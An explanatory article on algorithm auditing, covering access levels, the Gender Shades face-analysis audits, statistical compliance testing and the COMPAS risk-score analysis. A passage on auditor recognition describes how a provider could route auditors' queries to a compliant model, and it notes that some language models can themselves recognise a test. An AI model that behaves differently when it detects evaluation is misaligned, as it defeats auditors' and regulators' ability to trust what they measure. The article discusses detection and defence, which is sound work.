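# Algorithm auditing: how learned models are inspected and what auditors can see

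## What an algorithm audit is and how it differs from a test

An algorithm audit is an independent examination of an automated system against a stated standard, which may be a law, a technical norm or a claim the owner makes about the system. Auditors have examined software that screens job applicants, scores defendants, ranks patients, picks welfare recipients for investigation or writes text. The practice grew out of field experiments on housing and job discrimination in the 1970s. Researchers began applying those methods to internet platforms in the 2010s, when the phrase "algorithm audit" came into use.

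Many of the systems that auditors now examine are learned models. A training procedure derives the rules of such a model from records of past cases, so no programmer writes them out. This changes what an auditor can find out by inspecting the model.

### A loan model in four numbers

Suppose a lender wants to predict which applicants will repay. It holds records of past borrowers, with three facts about each: income, existing debt, and years at the current address. A very small learned model could combine the three like this, with income and debt in tens of thousands of dollars:

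score = 0.6 × income − 0.9 × debt + 0.3 × years at address − 2.0

The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into a probability of repayment, and the lender approves anyone at 50% or above. The training program set the four numbers, rather than anyone at the lender. It started from arbitrary values, compared the resulting predictions with what past borrowers had done, adjusted each number slightly to reduce the error, and repeated this until the error stopped falling. Numbers set this way are called the model's weights.

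Two applicants each earn $40,000 and owe $10,000. One has lived at the same address for six years, which gives a score of 2.4 − 0.9 + 1.8 − 2.0 = 1.3 and a probability of 79%. The other moved a year ago, which gives a score of −0.2 and a probability of 45%. The lender approves the first applicant and refuses the second.

An auditor who asks for the source code will find instructions to multiply, add and compare with one half. The same code would run with different weights. If the lender had trained the model on another town's records, the weight on years at address might be zero, and the same code would give both applicants the same answer. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, similarly argued that no algorithm disclosed by the large platforms of their day would contain a line that checks for race and then discriminates. They suggested treating harmful discrimination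 as a product of an algorithm together with its data. Their example was Reddit, a discussion site that published most of its ranking code. Expert programmers read that code and disagreed publicly about what it did, and the people who made headway did so by feeding data into it.

An auditor can read the weights of a model that has only four, but this helps much less with a neural network, which computes many weighted sums in layers. Each layer takes the previous layer's results as its input, and the intermediate results for one applicant are the network's activations. The weights stay fixed once training ends, while the activations change with every input. A large language model has billions of weights, and an auditor can't expect to find one that stands for "years at address".

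The code and weights also don't show whether the training target, the quantity a model learns to predict, matches what the lender cares about. Here the target is whether a past borrower repaid, but the lender may care about something else, such as profit or whether a loan pushes a family into hardship. The records also hold no outcomes for people the lender refused, so the model's predictions about such people are guesses based on those the lender accepted.

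### Passing a test and failing an audit

A test runs a system on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with what the tester expected. An audit is broader. The International Organization for Standardization, ISO (2026), defines it in its current guidelines for auditors as a systematic, independent and documented process of obtaining objective evidence and evaluating it to determine how far the audit criteria are met. These criteria are requirements that can come from statutes, contracts, industry standards or an organisation's own policies. The guidelines include tests as one way to obtain evidence, alongside observation and measurement. IEEE (2008), a professional body for engineers, made a similar distinction in a software engineering standard that it now marks as historical, listing audits as a separate type of review alongside inspections, walk-throughs, and technical and management reviews.

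The loan model shows why the difference matters. Suppose the worry is that the lender treats immigrants unfairly. A tester writes 500 pairs of applications, identical except for the applicant's country of birth, and expects the same decision within each pair. The model has no input for country of birth, so the decisions match in all 500 pairs and the model passes.

An auditor starts from a criterion. Suppose a lending rule requires every national group's approval rate to be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate. (US agencies use a similar ratio as a warning sign in employment cases.) The auditor, who doesn't work for the lender, repeats the paired test and again finds no problem, then examines last year's decisions, the training records and the design documents, and interviews the loan officers who can override the software. The lender approved 60% of applicants born in the country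 and 42% of recent immigrants, a ratio of 0.70, which is below the required 0.80. The model's weights suggest that a reason is the importance it gives to years at the current address, since recent immigrants have few. The auditor reports the criterion, the evidence and the finding that the lender does not comply.

A model can also fail a test but pass an audit. A tester who expects years at address to make no difference will record a failure on the two applicants above. An auditor may find that no rule forbids a lender to consider years at address, that the documents justify its use, and that approval rates are acceptable.

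An audit report should also state what the auditor could not see. The previous edition of ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2018) recommended that auditors report significant obstacles and any unresolved disagreement with the audited organisation. It also treated independence as a matter of degree, allowing internal audits provided that the auditors were independent of the function being audited where practicable.

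### From paired applicants to paired names

Algorithm auditing takes the word "audit" more from social science than from accounting. According to Sandvig and colleagues, government economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the first audit studies in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. In an in-person study, two hired testers with matched stories approach the same landlord, employer or car dealer, and the researchers compare how they are treated. But two people always differ in more than race, so a correspondence study uses résumés instead of testers. Researchers write equivalent résumés, randomly assign each a name that signals race, send them to real employers and count the replies. In the best-known example, a 2003 experiment by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more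 callbacks than those with black-sounding names.

Audit studies deceive their subjects and waste their time without their consent. Researchers have mostly accepted this because the evidence bears on serious wrongs and is hard to get otherwise. In the terms used above, an audit study is a test that outsiders run, with a law as the criterion.

A well-known early study applied the same idea to an automated system. In 2012, a web search for "Latanya Sweeney" brought up an advertisement suggesting that someone of that name had an arrest record. The advertiser, Instant Checkmate, sells public records, and its database held no arrest record under that name. A search for "Kristen Sparrow" brought up no Instant Checkmate advertisement, although the database did hold an arrest record for her. In *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, Sweeney (2013) investigated whether this was a pattern. Her starting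 hypothesis was that advertisements suggestive of arrest would appear equally often whatever race a name suggested.

Google's explanation page showed that the advertisements matched an exact first and last name, so Sweeney needed the names of real people. She chose 63 first names that parents gave far more often to black babies than to white babies, or the reverse, nearly all of them from two earlier studies of birth records. She then collected 2,184 full names of real people with those first names, from searches for professionals with degrees and from a site that indexes people's online presence. Among the people whose photographs she could find, 88% of those with black-identifying names appeared to be black and 96% of those with white-identifying names appeared to be white, which supports using first names as a proxy for race.

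She searched each full name once on google.com and once on reuters.com, a news site that carried Google's advertisements. She ran the searches over about a month in autumn 2012, from different machines and at different times of day, and cleared the browser's stored history before each one. On the Reuters site, 60% of the 488 Instant Checkmate advertisements for black-identifying names used the word "arrest", compared with 48% of the 638 for white-identifying names. Advertisements for black-identifying names were therefore about 25% more likely to use the word. The probability of chance alone producing such a gap was below 0.1% on a chi-square test. On Google's own site, the word appeared in 92% of the 366 advertisements for black-identifying names and 80% of the 66 for white-identifying names.

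Only about 13 of the white-name advertisements on Google's site were neutral, so any ratio based on them is unreliable. The chi-square test also treats every advertisement as independent, but the advertisements were for about sixty first names, and the wording clustered by name. On Reuters, "Darnell" drew arrest wording 84% of the time and "Jill" 23%. The real uncertainty is therefore probably larger than the test indicates. There were exceptions, such as "Dustin", a name given mostly to white babies, which drew arrest wording in 81% of cases on Reuters. The overall gap was still in the same direction on both sites.

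Sweeney used the four-fifths ratio, a criterion borrowed from employment regulators. On Reuters, 40% of the advertisements for black-identifying names were neutral, compared with 52% for white-identifying names. Dividing 40 by 52 gives 0.77, just under the threshold of 0.8. She stated that employment law did not apply to the advertisements themselves. The study thus had a careful test, an independent examiner and a published report, but its criterion came from another field.

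Sweeney's study could not explain why advertisements with arrest wording appeared more often beside black-identifying names. An advertiser may give Google several texts for the same search. Google's software shows them equally often at first, then shifts towards whichever draws the most clicks. The advertiser, Instant Checkmate, may have attached the arrest wording more often to black-identifying names. Or it may have supplied the same texts for everyone, and the software may have learned to favour "arrest" beside black-identifying names because readers clicked on it more often there. The company told Sweeney that it assigned texts by groups of last names, without regard to first names. She found that most names with Instant Checkmate advertisements on both of the sites she studied drew different wording on each, so the choice of text lay at least partly with Google's software. To learn more,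 she would have needed the advertiser's list of texts and Google's record of clicks, and she had neither.

### Five ways to examine a platform

The following year, Sandvig and colleagues described five designs open to researchers in this position. They noted that older housing studies sampled many landlords to estimate how common discrimination was, so no single landlord mattered much. By contrast, an algorithm audit usually targets one company, which can object and has lawyers.

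In a code audit, researchers obtain the algorithm itself. A precedent dates from 1984, when US regulators made airline reservation systems disclose their ranking criteria and weightings to anyone who asked. One such system, American Airlines' SABRE, had listed the airline's own flights ahead of better ones. But companies guard their code as a trade secret, and publishing it helps spammers game it, which is why Reddit kept part of its voting code secret. Giving the code to trusted experts in confidence would remove that danger, but as the loan model shows, the experts could not tell from the code alone what a learned system does.

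In a user survey, also called a "noninvasive user audit", researchers ask ordinary users about their experiences on a platform or collect their searches and results. This doesn't disturb the platform, but the researchers don't control any of the conditions, so a finding that poorer users get worse results has many possible causes. They also need a sample that varies enough in race or income to detect differences, and people misreport their own behaviour, in some surveys as much as half the time.

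Scraping means sending a platform many automated requests and recording the replies. A journalist at *The Atlantic* used it to count 76,897 film micro-genres in Netflix's recommendation system. Sweeney's searches come closest to this design, although she typed more than half of them by hand. Scraping suits information that anyone can look up. It usually breaks a site's terms of service, and one of the paper's co-authors had received legal advice that it was almost certainly a crime under the US computer fraud statute as it stood in 2014.

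Researchers who create false accounts, or "sock puppets", come closest to the classic experiment. Programs pose as users who differ in only one trait, which can be something real people would hesitate to disclose, such as HIV status. The legal risk is at least as great as for scraping, because the researchers feed false data into the platform, and enough of it could disturb the system they are studying.

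Recruited users, paid or volunteer, can do what the programs would have done, and a person with an ordinary account is unlikely to break rules against bots. Sandvig and colleagues thought this design the most promising, though they found it absurd that the law would allow hiring a person to act like a computer program but forbid the program itself. Their ranking therefore depends heavily on American law at the time. Their description of what each design can observe has aged better. Every design except the code audit is limited to observing the system from the outside.

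### What an auditor can reach

Ten years later, the main question had become how far inside a model an auditor can get. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) sorted audits by access, using terms from software security testing. Several of their categories depend on gradients. A gradient is the rate at which an output changes as an input or a weight changes. In the loan model, the score rises by 0.3 for each extra year at an address, so the gradient for that input is 0.3. In a large network with thousands of inputs, an auditor can use gradients to choose which ones to alter instead of finding them by trial and error.

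| Access | What the auditor gets | Techniques it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs and sees outputs | Test sets; attacks written by hand; automated searches that need no gradients; attacks built on another model and carried over |
| Grey-box | Also sees some internal information, such as output probabilities or some activations | Everything above, and attacks guided by the probabilities if the developer reveals them |
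| De facto white-box | Runs any procedure on the model through an interface, but cannot copy the weights | Everything above, and gradient-based attacks, attacks on the activations themselves, study of internal mechanisms, and fine-tuning |
| White-box | Examines and runs the whole model, including weights, activations and gradients | Everything above, and copying the weights |
| Outside-the-box | Sees code, documents, training data, deployment details and internal test results | Review of methods and data; tests aimed at what the developer left untested |

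In auditing, an attack is an input designed to make the system fail. Fine-tuning is a short round of further training, which auditors can use to check whether the model still has an ability the developer suppressed. Outside-the-box access, to materials such as documents, is independent of the other kinds of access. An auditor may have every document but no way to run the model, or may be able to run the model without having any documents.

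With slightly more access to the loan model, an auditor can learn much more. With black-box access, the auditor sees only "approve" or "refuse" and must try many applications to find where the answer flips. If the lender also reveals exact probabilities, which is grey-box access, the auditor can convert each one back into a score, and four well-chosen applications are enough to solve for all four weights. No such shortcut recovers a whole neural network, but probabilities still reveal more than they seem to, which is one reason developers hesitate to share them. Neither queries nor weights would reveal that the lender trained only on people it had already accepted, so the auditor needs outside-the-box access to discover that.

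Casper and colleagues argue that a finite number of black-box queries can show that a failure exists but can't show that none exists without further assumptions. Their example is a chatbot that may tailor its answers to a user's politics. With queries alone, an auditor can collect conversations and look for slanted replies. With white-box access, the auditor can train a small classifier to read from the chatbot's activations whether the user has said they are conservative or liberal. If no classifier can do this, the chatbot probably lacks the information it would need to tailor its answers, which is stronger evidence than any number of balanced replies. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test questions can patch the answers without fixing the flaw.

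The strength of this argument depends on the quality of the internal methods, which Casper and colleagues themselves call imperfect. When a classifier fails, the classifier itself may be poor. Another objection is security, since weights are valuable and dangerous to leak. Casper and colleagues propose keeping the weights on the developer's servers and letting auditors work through an interface or on site. Google told European lawmakers in 2021 that checking inputs and outputs would always be a better way to verify performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. It is fairly close to what Sandvig and colleagues had concluded about source code alone, but white-box access provides the weights, which contain what the model learned, rather than the source code.

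A harder problem is that the auditors with the most access to a system are often the ones whose findings outsiders have most reason to doubt, because they tend to be the least independent of the company. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists the usual levels of access: white-box for a company's own teams, grey-box for trusted third parties, and black-box for outside researchers and ordinary users. A great advantage of black-box methods is that nobody needs the company's permission to send a query. For deeper access, the company has to grant it or be compelled to by someone with the power to do so.

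### A field without an agreed standard

Sandvig and colleagues observed in 2014 that financial auditors compare accounts with standards of practice, and that algorithms had no such "accounting standard". Casper and colleagues found no widely adopted norms for AI audits as of January 2024. In 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues) still called the standards for how companies work with outside assessors "nascent". Companies that share non-public information usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. They can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what is made public.

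Researchers define the key terms differently. Casper and colleagues use "grey-box access" to mean a partial view of a model's internals. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a proposal for investigating incidents, uses it to mean access to a deployed system's logs, prompts and configuration, but not its internals. Two audits could therefore both be called grey-box and rely on almost entirely different kinds of evidence. Definitions of "audit" vary too. Brundage and colleagues reserve "frontier AI auditing" for third-party work on the most capable systems, done with deep, secure access to non-public information. A study of a new chatbot modeled on Sweeney's study of search advertisements would fall outside that definition.

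There is also no agreement on how much access is enough. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define the word. They propose three levels that combine access to the model with information about it, and they treat the time evaluators get as a separate matter. In 2025, two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

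An audit also needs a criterion to judge the system against, and without one it is only a test. For fairness in hiring, auditors can borrow the four-fifths ratio, and New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools by law. For the safety of general-purpose models, Vadlamani and colleagues find that much of the research relies on people knowing unsafe behaviour when they see it, which is not a standard an auditor can measure compliance with. The most advanced systems also change faster than the methods for evaluating them, Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, even though independent auditors have become a key part of plans to control those systems.

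Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit state how much confidence it supports, on a scale of four assurance levels. At the lowest level, where they place the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out material deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to do this for a frontier developer, even with assessors working inside it. Brundage and colleagues also want a body that can revoke bad auditors' accreditation, modeled on the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) was still asking in November 2026 who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so she has a stake in the answer.

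## Face analysis services: auditing with queries alone

Several technology companies sell face analysis as an online service. A customer's program sends a photograph to the company's servers and receives a description of the faces in it, which may include an estimated age and gender. An auditor can get black-box access by signing up as a customer, often without the company knowing about the audit.

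In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) used only queries to audit the gender classifiers sold by Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese service. They found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The project grew out of Buolamwini's own experience. In *Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)*, Buolamwini (2019) told a committee of the US Congress that face analysis software had failed to detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask.

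### A benchmark of parliamentarians

To audit accuracy with queries alone, an auditor needs inputs whose right answers are already known. A fixed set of such inputs is called a benchmark. Buolamwini and Gebru found few darker-skinned women in two existing face benchmarks. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark, only 22 of the 500 people (4.4%) were darker-skinned women, so a classifier could fail on all of them and still score above 95%.

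Buolamwini and Gebru built their own benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had high proportions of women, and their websites offered photographs under permissive licences. Annotators labelled gender from names, titles and appearance. A dermatologist decided each person's skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to assess the risk of skin cancer. They counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. Buolamwini and Gebru preferred skin type to race because racial categories differ between countries and each covers a wide range of skin tones.

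In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through the three services. The table shows the percentage of each group that each service got wrong.

| Service | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

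(The paper defines its error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which normally measures how often a given label is wrong. Its figures fit together only as the share of each group that the service mislabelled.)

The services' overall accuracy ranged from 88% to 94%, and a company could have advertised its overall figure alone. Yet darker-skinned women, 21% of the benchmark, accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors. Splitting the results by skin type alone would have hidden much of this disparity, because it would have grouped these women with darker-skinned men. Face++ misclassified a third of darker-skinned women but did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men.

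Gebru worked at Microsoft Research when the paper came out, so the audit was not fully independent of one of its three targets. But the portraits were public, and the paper described the benchmark in enough detail for others to rebuild it.

### How much 271 faces can show

The benchmark contained 271 darker-skinned women, and IBM's classifier got 94 of them wrong. A different 271 women from the same population would probably have given a slightly different figure. Statisticians measure this sampling error with the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the error rate and n is the number of faces:

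√(0.347 × 0.653 / 271) ≈ 0.029

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 5.7 percentage points, to either side, from 29.0% to 40.4%. If auditors repeated the sampling many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true rate. The interval is narrow enough to support the main finding, since even 29% is far above the highest rate for lighter-skinned men. Ranking IBM below Face++ would require more precision, because the difference between their rates amounts to less than one face in the sample.

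The formula fails when a classifier makes no errors, because it then gives a standard error of zero. Microsoft's classifier made no errors on 385 lighter-skinned men. A common rule of thumb for such cases is to use 3/n as the upper limit on the error rate, which is 0.8% here.

The interval is also valid only if the 271 women were a random sample of the people the auditor cares about, and they weren't. About 97% of them sat in three African parliaments, and all of them appeared in official portraits. Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on photographs taken in less controlled conditions. A company therefore can't use this interval to predict how a classifier would handle its customers' phone pictures, and a larger sample of parliamentarians wouldn't fix that.

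### What could have caused the gap

Most of the darker-skinned people in the benchmark came from African parliaments and most of the lighter-skinned people from Nordic ones, so differences between the photographs might have explained the result. Portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting than the others. Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on the 437 South Africans, 91 of them lighter-skinned, because their portraits were the most consistent. The three services still misclassified 24% to 36% of darker-skinned women and at most 1.6% of lighter-skinned men. Photo quality is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation, although this comparison included only 64 lighter-skinned men.

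The obvious explanation is that the training data included too few darker-skinned women, but this remained a guess because none of the three companies disclosed what data it had used. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that darker skin may go together with face shapes, or with ways of presenting gender, that were rare in the training data, so skin colour itself may not have been the problem.

An auditor could narrow this down with more queries, for example by changing only the skin tone in a photograph and checking whether the answer changed. But to find out why the model learned to respond as it did, the auditor would need outside-the-box access to the training records, and ideally the chance to retrain the model on different data.

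### The second audit

In December 2017 the researchers sent the three companies the paper with all company names removed, and the named results became public in February 2018. IBM released a new version of its service in 66 days, and Microsoft and Face++ took about 190 days. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, ran the benchmark again in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

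| Service | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 (%) | Error on darker-skinned women, 2018 (%) | Gap between worst and best groups, 2018 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 17.0 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | not audited | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| Amazon | not audited | 31.4 | 31.4 |

The original three also reduced their overall error rates, by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, with overall error rates of 8.7% and 6.6%, performed much as the others had a year earlier. This suggests that naming the companies made them act, but doesn't prove it, because nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017 and they may have been improving too. IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions, which is better evidence that the naming had an effect.

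The gains may be smaller on other photographs. The researchers had not released the benchmark, but a company could rebuild it from the paper's description and tune its model to similar faces. IBM made a replica and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of what Raji and Buolamwini measured. Most of the difference is probably because IBM included only answers in which its model had more than 99% confidence, while Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer. But they left out faces that a service failed to detect, which favours services that miss difficult faces.

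Some improvements also had a downside for the people in the photographs. Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020), in *Saving Face*, warned that well-intentioned audits can harm the populations they are meant to protect. IBM had responded to criticism of its classifier by assembling a more varied dataset of faces from the photo site Flickr, without the consent of the people pictured.

### Amazon's objections

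Amazon disputed the second audit in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, a post by Matt Wood, who managed artificial intelligence at AWS, the company's cloud division. Rekognition is Amazon's face service.

Wood mainly objected that the researchers had tested the wrong feature. Facial analysis estimates attributes such as gender, while facial recognition matches a face to a particular person, and he wrote that the two use different technology and training data. The technology think tank ITIF made the same objection to the press coverage in its *Note to Press* (2019). According to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019), researchers including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio replied that bias in one system is a reason for concern about the other.

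Wood was right that nobody can convert an error rate for classifying gender into one for identification, but the researchers' concern turned out to be reasonable. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms on whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm, and often most common for African American women. The institute did not test Amazon's product, which Wood said nobody could download for testing outside the company's cloud.

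He also complained that the researchers had not stated their confidence threshold, and pointed out that Amazon told police to use 99% for recognition. Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed* summarises her answer that a model can give wrong answers with high confidence and that many users keep the default settings. The Washington County Sheriff's Office, an Amazon customer, said it set no threshold, though it later added that it used the matches only as leads.

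Amazon had updated Rekognition in November 2018, three months after the audit, so Wood called the audited version outdated. Buolamwini replied that customers may go on using old versions, and asked how many had switched. The audit described the version on sale in August but couldn't show how the new one performed. Wood cited Amazon's own test of the new version, on 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, which found no significant difference in gender classification. Buolamwini objected that Amazon had given too little information about the images. For example, "African American" covers a wide range of skin tones, so a test could include many African American faces but few dark-skinned ones.

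These figures do not describe the services on sale in late 2026. IBM closed its face service in 2020. That year Amazon also paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not let police use its own until there was a federal law. The surviving services have had eight years to change, so measuring their current error rates would require a new audit with new faces.

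### An audit as a hypothesis test

*Gender Shades* measured gaps between groups without setting a limit on how large a gap may be. To judge compliance, an auditor needs both a limit and a rule for handling sampling error. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test. They write a requirement as a function g of the model f and call the model compliant when g(f) is zero or less.

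Suppose a regulator allows a gap of five percentage points between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. (No regulator has set this rule; it serves only as an example.) Then

g(f) = error for darker-skinned women − error for lighter-skinned men − 0.05

The auditor starts from a presumption, called the null hypothesis, and rejects it only if the evidence against it is strong. The auditor must also choose how often the test may wrongly reject a true presumption, called the tolerance, and state assumptions about how the evidence arose, such as that the faces are a random sample.

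The result can depend on whether the auditor presumes that a service complies. In August 2018 Face++ had error rates of 4.1% and 0.5% for the two groups, a gap of 3.6 points with a standard error of about 1.3 points. If the tolerance is 5 points, the gap has to be about 2.1 points above or below it to overturn the auditor's presumption. Face++ therefore passes if the auditor presumes compliance, because its gap is not above 7.1 points, and fails if the auditor presumes non-compliance, because its gap is not below 2.9. Microsoft passes and IBM fails under either presumption. If Face++'s error rates stayed the same, testing a little over twice as many faces would be enough to show that it complies.

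Cen and Alur connect this to the legal burden of proof. A company gains by handing over as little evidence as possible if the auditor must prove a violation, but it has a reason to provide more if it must prove its own compliance.

The choice of criterion matters as much as the presumption. As an illustration, Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan (2022), in *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law*, suggest requiring a classifier's accuracy on any group to be more than 60% of its accuracy on everyone else. IBM's 2017 classifier was right about 65% of darker-skinned women and 94% of everyone else, a ratio of 0.69, so it would have passed. Under a four-fifths rule, IBM's classifier would have failed, but Microsoft's would have passed with a ratio of 0.81, even though it got a fifth of darker-skinned women wrong.

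Running many tests also makes a false alarm more likely, a problem Cen and Alur mention. An auditor who makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one. A stricter tolerance for each comparison corrects this but requires more faces.

### When a provider recognises the auditor

Cen and Alur write that the results of black-box audits are guaranteed to be faithful to how an AI system would behave in practice. This is true only if the company uses the same model to answer auditors and customers, and Cen and Alur list manipulation among the problems for future work. Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests in a similar way, by installing software in diesel cars that recognised a test and reduced pollution only while it lasted.

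A simple argument shows how serious the problem is. Suppose a company has a model f that breaks the rule and a model h that obeys it. Its software sends any query that it recognises as an auditor's to h, and every other query to f. A second company is honest and uses h for everyone. If the first company's software never misses an auditor, then the auditor receives the answers h(x) from both companies. Any decision rule works from those answers alone, so it must return "non-compliant" equally often for both. An auditor who presumes compliance and accuses honest companies at most 5% of the time will therefore catch the dishonest one at most 5% of the time. Sending more queries doesn't help, because they all go to h. (Some language models can also recognise a test themselves, without any such arrangement by the company.)

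The most direct defence is to make some queries look like a customer's. The auditor can use ordinary accounts and photographs that have never been published, and spread the queries over several weeks. If customers get very different results from the auditor, a few hidden queries are enough to detect it. Suppose a company shows a known auditor an error rate of 2% for darker-skinned women, while customers get 34.7%. The auditor sends 20 new photographs from an ordinary account and flags the company if three or more answers are wrong. This rule catches the company about 99% of the time, and would falsely accuse an honest company with a 2% error rate less than 1% of the time. Smaller differences need more hidden queries, and each one increases the risk that the company will notice. An auditor can avoid that risk by asking real customers to share answers they have already received, but has to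 check that they didn't share only the bad ones.

A second defence is for the auditor to hold correct answers that the company doesn't know. In gender classification, a company can then hide its errors only by giving right answers, so cheating becomes more expensive because it requires a better classifier or people to look at the photographs. But the defence is weak when the criterion is an approval rate. The lender in the earlier example approved 42% of recent immigrants and needed 48% to comply, so it could approve six more in every hundred whenever it recognised the auditor. If those six were borderline cases with a 45% chance of repaying, approving them would be a mistake 55% of the time, and refusing them a mistake 45% of the time. The switch would add only 0.6 expected mistakes per hundred applicants, which even an auditor who knew exactly who would repay could hardly detect in a sample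 of a few hundred.

Another approach is to tie the company to one model. It could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its weights, a short code that would change if any weight changed, and attach to each answer a mathematical proof that the model with that fingerprint produced it. The proof need not reveal the weights. Customers would have to receive these proofs too, or the company could use the fingerprinted model for auditors and another for everyone else. Producing the proofs takes far more computation than running the model, and the company would have to agree to do it or be legally required to.

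## The COMPAS risk score: auditing from court records

COMPAS is a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Its maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), sells it to public agencies and keeps the exact formula secret. Outside auditors can't choose inputs to test it with, as auditors of face analysis services could when they chose which photographs to send. They therefore have less than black-box access and have to work from scores that agencies have already given to people.

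COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. In a user guide, Northpointe described the tool as a statistical assessment to support professional judgement about placing offenders in the community. Staff fill in 137 items from interviews and criminal records, and the software turns some of them into scores from 1 to 10. Separate scores estimate the risks of recidivism (committing a new offence), violence and missing a court date. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Broward County in Florida used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

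### From scores to error rates

In 2016 ProPublica journalists investigated whether COMPAS scores were accurate and whether they were biased against some groups. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes their method. Florida has strong open-records laws, so the journalists could request the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014, but they did not get the model. They kept only the records of the 11,757 people scored before trial.

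To find out whether these people reoffended, the journalists downloaded about 80,000 criminal records up to 1 April 2016 from the county clerk's website. They matched the two sets of records by first name, last name and date of birth. Typing errors in names and dates caused some wrong matches. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% were matched wrongly, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. Jail and prison records showed how long each person had been locked up during the follow-up period.

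Northpointe's guide described the score as a prediction of a new misdemeanour or felony within two years, so the journalists counted a person as a reoffender if police arrested and jailed them for a new offence within two years of the assessment. They left out most minor violations, such as traffic tickets, as well as arrests for missing a court hearing and charges for crimes committed before the assessment.

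They also needed a cut-off to turn the 1-to-10 score into a yes-or-no prediction that could be checked. They treated every score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending because, according to Northpointe's guide, supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones.

The journalists believed they had two years of follow-up for the remaining 7,214 people. The table shows the results for the two largest groups.

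| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 5 or more, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Score of 5 or more, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Score of 4 or less, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Score of 4 or less, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |

The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders who had a score of 5 or more. For black defendants it was 805 out of 1,795, nearly twice the rate for white defendants. The false negative rate, the share of reoffenders who had a low score, was higher for white defendants than for black defendants.

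ProPublica also ran a logistic regression, which estimates how each of several factors changes the odds of a higher score. After adjusting for age, sex, earlier offences, the current charge and later reoffending, the journalists found that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a score of 5 or more.

### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe published a 37-page critique in which it argued that the scores predicted equally well for both groups, and the journalists' own table largely supports this. Among defendants with a score of 5 or more, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. This share is called the positive predictive value, and a score satisfies predictive parity if the value is the same in every group.

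The argument for this criterion is that a judge needs a score of 7 to indicate the same risk of reoffending for every defendant. The judge can't know whether a defendant will reoffend, so a false positive rate, which covers only people who didn't, is of little direct use.

Northpointe also objected to the cut-off, saying the journalists had inflated the false positive rate by counting medium scores as well as high ones. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answered that the disparity was starker when only high scores (8 or more) were counted, with false positive rates of 16% for black defendants and 5% for white defendants. The ratio between the two groups' rates did rise, from about two to three, but the gap shrank from 21 percentage points to 11.

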